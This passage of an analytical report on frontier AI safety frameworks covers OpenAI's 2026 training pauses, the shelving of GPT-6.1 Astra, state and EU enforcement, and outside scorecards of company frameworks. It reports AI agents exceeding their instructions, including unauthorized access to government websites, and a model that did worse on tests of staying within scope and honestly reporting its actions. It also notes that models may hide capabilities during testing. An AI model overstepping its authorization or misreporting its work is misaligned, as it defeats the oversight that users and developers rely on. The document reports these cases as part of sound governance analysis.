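OpenAI slowed or stopped work several times over the following months. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited version fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. This was management's decision, because OpenAI had not yet found that any model might be Critical.

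The framework mattered more in August, when the finding that Astra might be Critical led OpenAI to tighten its controls and hold back much of the work on the model. OpenAI linked the two-week pause in reinforcement learning to both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. OpenAI said training of its most advanced models would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but it published no threshold for judging whether that condition had been met.

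On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to put into ChatGPT the following month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent than its predecessor in completing tasks, but Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse on tests of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and whether it reported what it had done. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI would not release the model at all. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

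The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for either of those two tests. Jain justified the decision by citing OpenAI's "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment", which sounds much more like a company standard than a rule in the framework. One could still argue that the framework applied, because safeguards against loss of control are harder to trust when a model oversteps its instructions.

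Management used its own discretion in imposing the July restrictions and the September pause, and probably in deciding on GPT-6.1 Astra. The framework accounts for much of what happened to Astra in August, but management had some discretion there too, because OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety advisers' recommendations. A new chief executive could have made the opposite choice in September without changing the framework.

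Some of this caution may also have less flattering explanations. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A training pause may therefore have set it back less than usual. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Neither fact shows that the safety concerns were insincere, and shelving a nearly finished product just for good publicity would be expensive.

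Anthropic, by contrast, argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The claim may be true, but outsiders have little way to check it. A company that pauses is not necessarily less safe than one that sees no need to.

### Who can enforce the promises

When Google delayed its report in 2025, the lawmakers could do little except write a letter. California and the European Union have since turned some of the voluntary promises into legal duties.

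California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For companies this large, the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably do more harm than the fine.

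A repeat of the Gemini 2.5 Pro delay would probably be illegal under SB 53. The law exempts access that a company gives mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but Google would struggle to show that it gave hundreds of millions of free users access mainly for that purpose.

The promises that slowed Astra may be harder to enforce by law. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. That document mostly covers models that OpenAI has already released, along with some internal uses, and it includes a promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But the promise of safeguards during development is in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI describes as partly a way to go beyond legal requirements. California can apparently enforce the *Frontier Governance Framework* much more directly than the *Preparedness Framework*.

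The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. From August 2026, the Act as adopted allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but because it did not sign the Code, outsiders will find it harder to compare its compliance with Google's or OpenAI's.

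The companies' newest promise is to hire outside auditors. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, had agreed to do so by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six. The commitments are voluntary, so an auditor may be able to expose a failure but cannot punish one. Minimum standards for the internal controls that the auditors are meant to check are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

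Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI wants Congress to require pre-release evaluations, independent assessment and incident reporting. Such a federal rule would also apply to Amazon and Microsoft.

Common rules should narrow the gap between company tiers in what they publish and when. They may also make companies' lists of risks more similar. The Code lists four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's legal framework and xAI's card for Grok 4.20 both cover all four. xAI may have had reasons other than the Code for covering them, but a shared list makes it easier to notice when a company leaves a risk out.

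SB 53 does less to even out the strength of the promises, because it holds each company to its own framework. A lawyer could easily show that Anthropic had missed a reporting deadline, but would struggle to prove that xAI had violated a procedure it "may utilize". Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones. If companies respond by making their precise promises vaguer, the frameworks will become more alike because the stronger ones have weakened.

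## What outside assessors found when they scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, and none scored above 34%. The researchers did this work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that had cut Anthropic's score in 2024. SaferAI released a first round of these ratings in July 2025, which Semafor covered in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

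The 65 criteria come from an earlier proposal by several of the same people, who adapted rules from aviation, nuclear power and banking. They call the benchmark aspirational, so the differences between companies are more informative than the low totals.

### How SaferAI awarded the points

The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, and risk analysis covers how much danger it will accept and where it sets its thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards and later checks that they still work. Governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits the result.

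On each criterion, a company scores 0% if its framework never mentions the subject and 10% if the framework only acknowledges it. Increasingly full commitments score 25%, 50% or 75%, and those close to exemplary score 90% or 100%. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
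|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |

Anthropic's first place means very little, because a single criterion accounts for about the whole difference between its score and OpenAI's. Anthropic got 100% for the frequency of its tests, because it fixed the interval between them in both months and computing power, and OpenAI got 0%. After weighting, that criterion is worth 1.25 points of the final score.

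### The break comes after OpenAI

The three leaders average 29% and the other four about 18%, a gap of roughly 11 points. Anthropic and OpenAI account for nearly all of that gap. Google DeepMind scores one point less than Meta and only two more than Microsoft and Amazon. Grouped by these scores alone, Anthropic and OpenAI would be in one tier and the other five companies in another, with a 12-point drop between OpenAI and Meta.

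OpenAI scores higher than Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI in each of the four parts, so it would stay ahead of them however the parts were weighted. Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is less secure. The two companies have the same average across identification, analysis and treatment, and Meta leads only because it does slightly less badly on governance. If treatment counted twice as much as each of the other parts, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22% to 21%. The two frameworks are therefore best treated as about level, which still weakens the case for putting Google DeepMind in a higher tier.

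The size of the gap also depends on the subject. On treatment, which includes describing safeguards, the leaders average 35% and the other four 19%. On analysis, which includes saying how much risk is too much, the averages are 23% and 19%.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored about the same as the other four companies on whether they will halt development if they can't put the necessary safeguards in place. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each got 50%, Microsoft and Amazon 25%, and Google DeepMind 10%, so both groups average about 37%. xAI's score looks generous, since the company says only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down, and METR found no conditions for halting development in its framework. But even if xAI had received 25%, the other four would have averaged 31%, slightly below the leading three.

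### What the leaders could copy

Each of the other four companies beats all three leaders on something:

- **Meta** gets 41% for risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could contribute to a disaster. Anthropic gets 29%, OpenAI 18% and Google DeepMind 13%. One of Meta's published scenarios is an AI that breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help.
- **Amazon** gets 74% for the security measures that protect its models, against 40% for Anthropic and OpenAI and 25% for Google DeepMind. It spends nearly three pages on them and names the encryption standards it uses.
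- **Microsoft** gets 50% for internal audit, against 25% for Anthropic, 10% for Google DeepMind and nothing for OpenAI. Its framework comes under the company's ordinary independent audit, though Microsoft doesn't make clear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedure.
- **xAI** shares the top mark, 50%, for publishing its risk models. It describes five steps towards a chemical or biological weapon at which AI might help. The three leaders get 25% each.

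Stelling and colleagues used such cases to calculate a "peer ceiling", which combines the best score any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights. A company that matched all of these best scores would get 54%, three times the median of 18%.

The ceiling is useful evidence against the excuse that stronger commitments are impossible to write, because companies have already written them. It doesn't show that one company could carry them all out. A firm with less capable models can also easily promise a great deal if it never expects to reach the thresholds, and companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI hold the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

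SaferAI also had a conflict of interest, because it helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that then came third with 24%. G42 isn't one of the seven companies compared here, so its score doesn't affect the tier gap. It did get the best marks for external audit and for a risk committee of senior managers, but these raise the ceiling by only about a point and a half.

### A panel gives Google DeepMind a better mark

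The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, published in July, gave a rather different ranking. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The reviewers included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. They read company documents, research, news reports and answers to a survey that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta completed and xAI did not.

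The index has six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. Another, risk assessment, covers the tests companies actually carry out. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each area and then averages the six results.

| Company | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Overall grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | 2.01 |
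| Meta | C- | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | D | D- | F | 0.65 |

On this scale a C is worth 2.0 and a B is worth 3.0. The leaders average about 2.3 for their frameworks, and Meta and xAI average about 1.35, a gap of roughly one grade. The overall scores are further apart, at 2.3 and 1.0. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is also larger overall, at about 0.7 compared with 0.3 for frameworks. Quoting the overall grades as evidence about frameworks therefore exaggerates the gap between the two groups.

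The gap between the three leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and the other two companies (Meta and xAI) has not been shrinking on this measure. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C for their frameworks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each got a D+, which put the leaders ahead by about half a grade on average. That gap doubled in the December edition, when all three leaders got a C+ and the other two stayed at D+. It was about the same the following summer. By then Meta had risen and Google DeepMind had slipped, so those two were closer together, but xAI had fallen further behind.

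The reviewers still criticized the leaders harshly. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Russell went further on the Future of Life Institute's summary page, saying that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes beyond the evidence, since a company can withdraw a promise to pause without planning to release something dangerous. But the panel is right that all four companies retreated. Because Meta was one of them, the other three were not simply dropping to the level where Meta already was.

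Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- between December and July, even though the company had dropped its main pause commitment in February. The reviewers liked the detail in its thresholds, its Responsible Scaling Officer and its provisions for outside review. Perhaps these outweighed the dropped commitment, but nobody outside the institute can check because it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

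### Why the rankings disagree

The Future of Life Institute graded the frameworks under SaferAI's headings and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own reviewers did the grading. The two assessments' findings that Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead are therefore not fully independent. Their disagreement about Google DeepMind is more interesting, because they had so much of the same material.

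Much of the difference between the scores comes from whether assessors judged only what the frameworks say or also what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks, ignoring model cards and published research. They took every promise at face value, including xAI's promise to share test results, which it broke. Google DeepMind scores lower on that basis because so much of its framework says what the company "may" do. It does better when reviewers consider its actual testing, where it gets the same C+ as Anthropic and OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues point to a third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which also covers practice and gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

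Neither approach is simply better. A framework's wording matters if a regulator or a journalist wants to hold the company to it, but good wording does nothing for the public if the company doesn't run the tests. SaferAI came closer to measuring whether the *frameworks* differ.

The scores also depend on how the assessors weighted each commitment. SaferAI fixed its weights in advance, which makes its results easy to check but can produce strange proportions. If Anthropic lost every point it had earned for its pause commitment, its total would fall by only about 1.6 points. Many critics would consider that far too little for the most important promise in the document. The institute's reviewers could give the pause as much weight as they liked, but that weight could vary from one reviewer or company to the next.

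The institute also did not grade Amazon or Microsoft, so its index can't show a gap between the three leaders and all of the other four. This omission probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement. In SaferAI's study, Amazon and Microsoft average 18% and Meta and xAI average 18.5%, so leaving out Amazon and Microsoft would barely have changed the result.

### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI's scores don't fully reflect quality. A company can earn marks for clearly defining a threshold even if the threshold is far too high, or for hiring an auditor even if the auditor is incompetent. The assessors also had to judge whether a vague passage deserved 25% or 50%. Two colleagues reviewed all the scores, and SaferAI published its reasons for each one, so readers can at least see where they disagree with a score.

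The institute's weakness is more political. It has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several panel members share its concerns. A worried panel might mark every company down, which would lower the grades without changing the gap between companies. The overall grades are more open to suspicion than the framework grades because they also take into account whether a company answered the institute's own survey, whether its leaders speak publicly about extreme risks, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could have an excellent safety framework and reject that statement. The framework grade includes none of these items, which is another reason to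 prefer it.

Both sets of scores are also out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, so its scores don't reflect the removal of the pause commitment or the new Risk Reports. The institute's reviewers could consider version 3.0, but Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect a month after they stopped collecting evidence. They also finished before OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 and the pauses that followed, so none of those events affected OpenAI's scores.

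### The standards of older industries

Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligent AI, make a more sweeping criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They argue that AI companies fail standards that mature industries meet when far less is at stake. They speak for themselves, not for the whole institute.

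They think a company should estimate the total risk its work poses to society and stop if the risk outweighs the benefit. Companies instead list the dangers they can foresee, test for each one, and add safeguards when a test comes back positive. Every step can go wrong. Nobody tests for a danger that isn't on the list. A test may fail to bring out an ability the model has, or the model may hide it, so a low score sets only a lower limit on what the model can do. Users often find ways around safeguards within days of a release.

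Collman and colleagues compare this to crossing a minefield. Avoiding the mines you can detect is sensible, but you also need a way to survive the ones you can't. The oil industry has procedures for identifying previously unknown risks after accidents and near misses, and nuclear plants have enough backup systems to survive several unexpected failures at once. NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

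SaferAI's results support much of this. None of the twelve companies states the maximum risk it will accept as a combination of how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say what chance of such harm it would tolerate. SaferAI's example of such a limit is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Nine of the twelve companies, including all three leaders, also score 0% for committing to look for kinds of danger that nobody has identified yet.

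The critique is somewhat dated, because Collman and colleagues reviewed five frameworks in versions that the companies have since replaced, including OpenAI's from 2023 and xAI's first draft. They focused mostly on Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks because they considered those two stronger, though their high ranking of Google DeepMind's is hard to reconcile with SaferAI's scores.

Collman and colleagues reject the usual defence of the frameworks, that AI risk management is young. They agree that good practice normally takes decades to develop, and that people drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt. But they argue that society could learn slowly about car safety because no number of car crashes could end civilisation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) is milder. It credits the frameworks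 with useful inventions, such as capability thresholds, but finds that companies often don't explain what they mean by risk or why they set a threshold where they did.

The companies have a fairly good excuse for the missing numbers, because the field is young. An airline can estimate the chance of a crash from decades of flights, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and a company that has to publish a figure will be tempted to choose a comfortable one. Even so, Collman and colleagues have a point that a guess is better than no figure, because critics could argue with it and it would show how much danger the company was prepared to impose on other people.

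The immaturity of AI science is a poor excuse for weak governance. Banks and nuclear operators have long used risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, and AI companies can adopt the same arrangements without any new science. The peer ceilings fit this explanation, at 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis. Google DeepMind gets 12% for governance, the lowest of the seven, despite belonging to one of the world's largest listed companies. It could already specify who, apart from its own executives, can stop a release.
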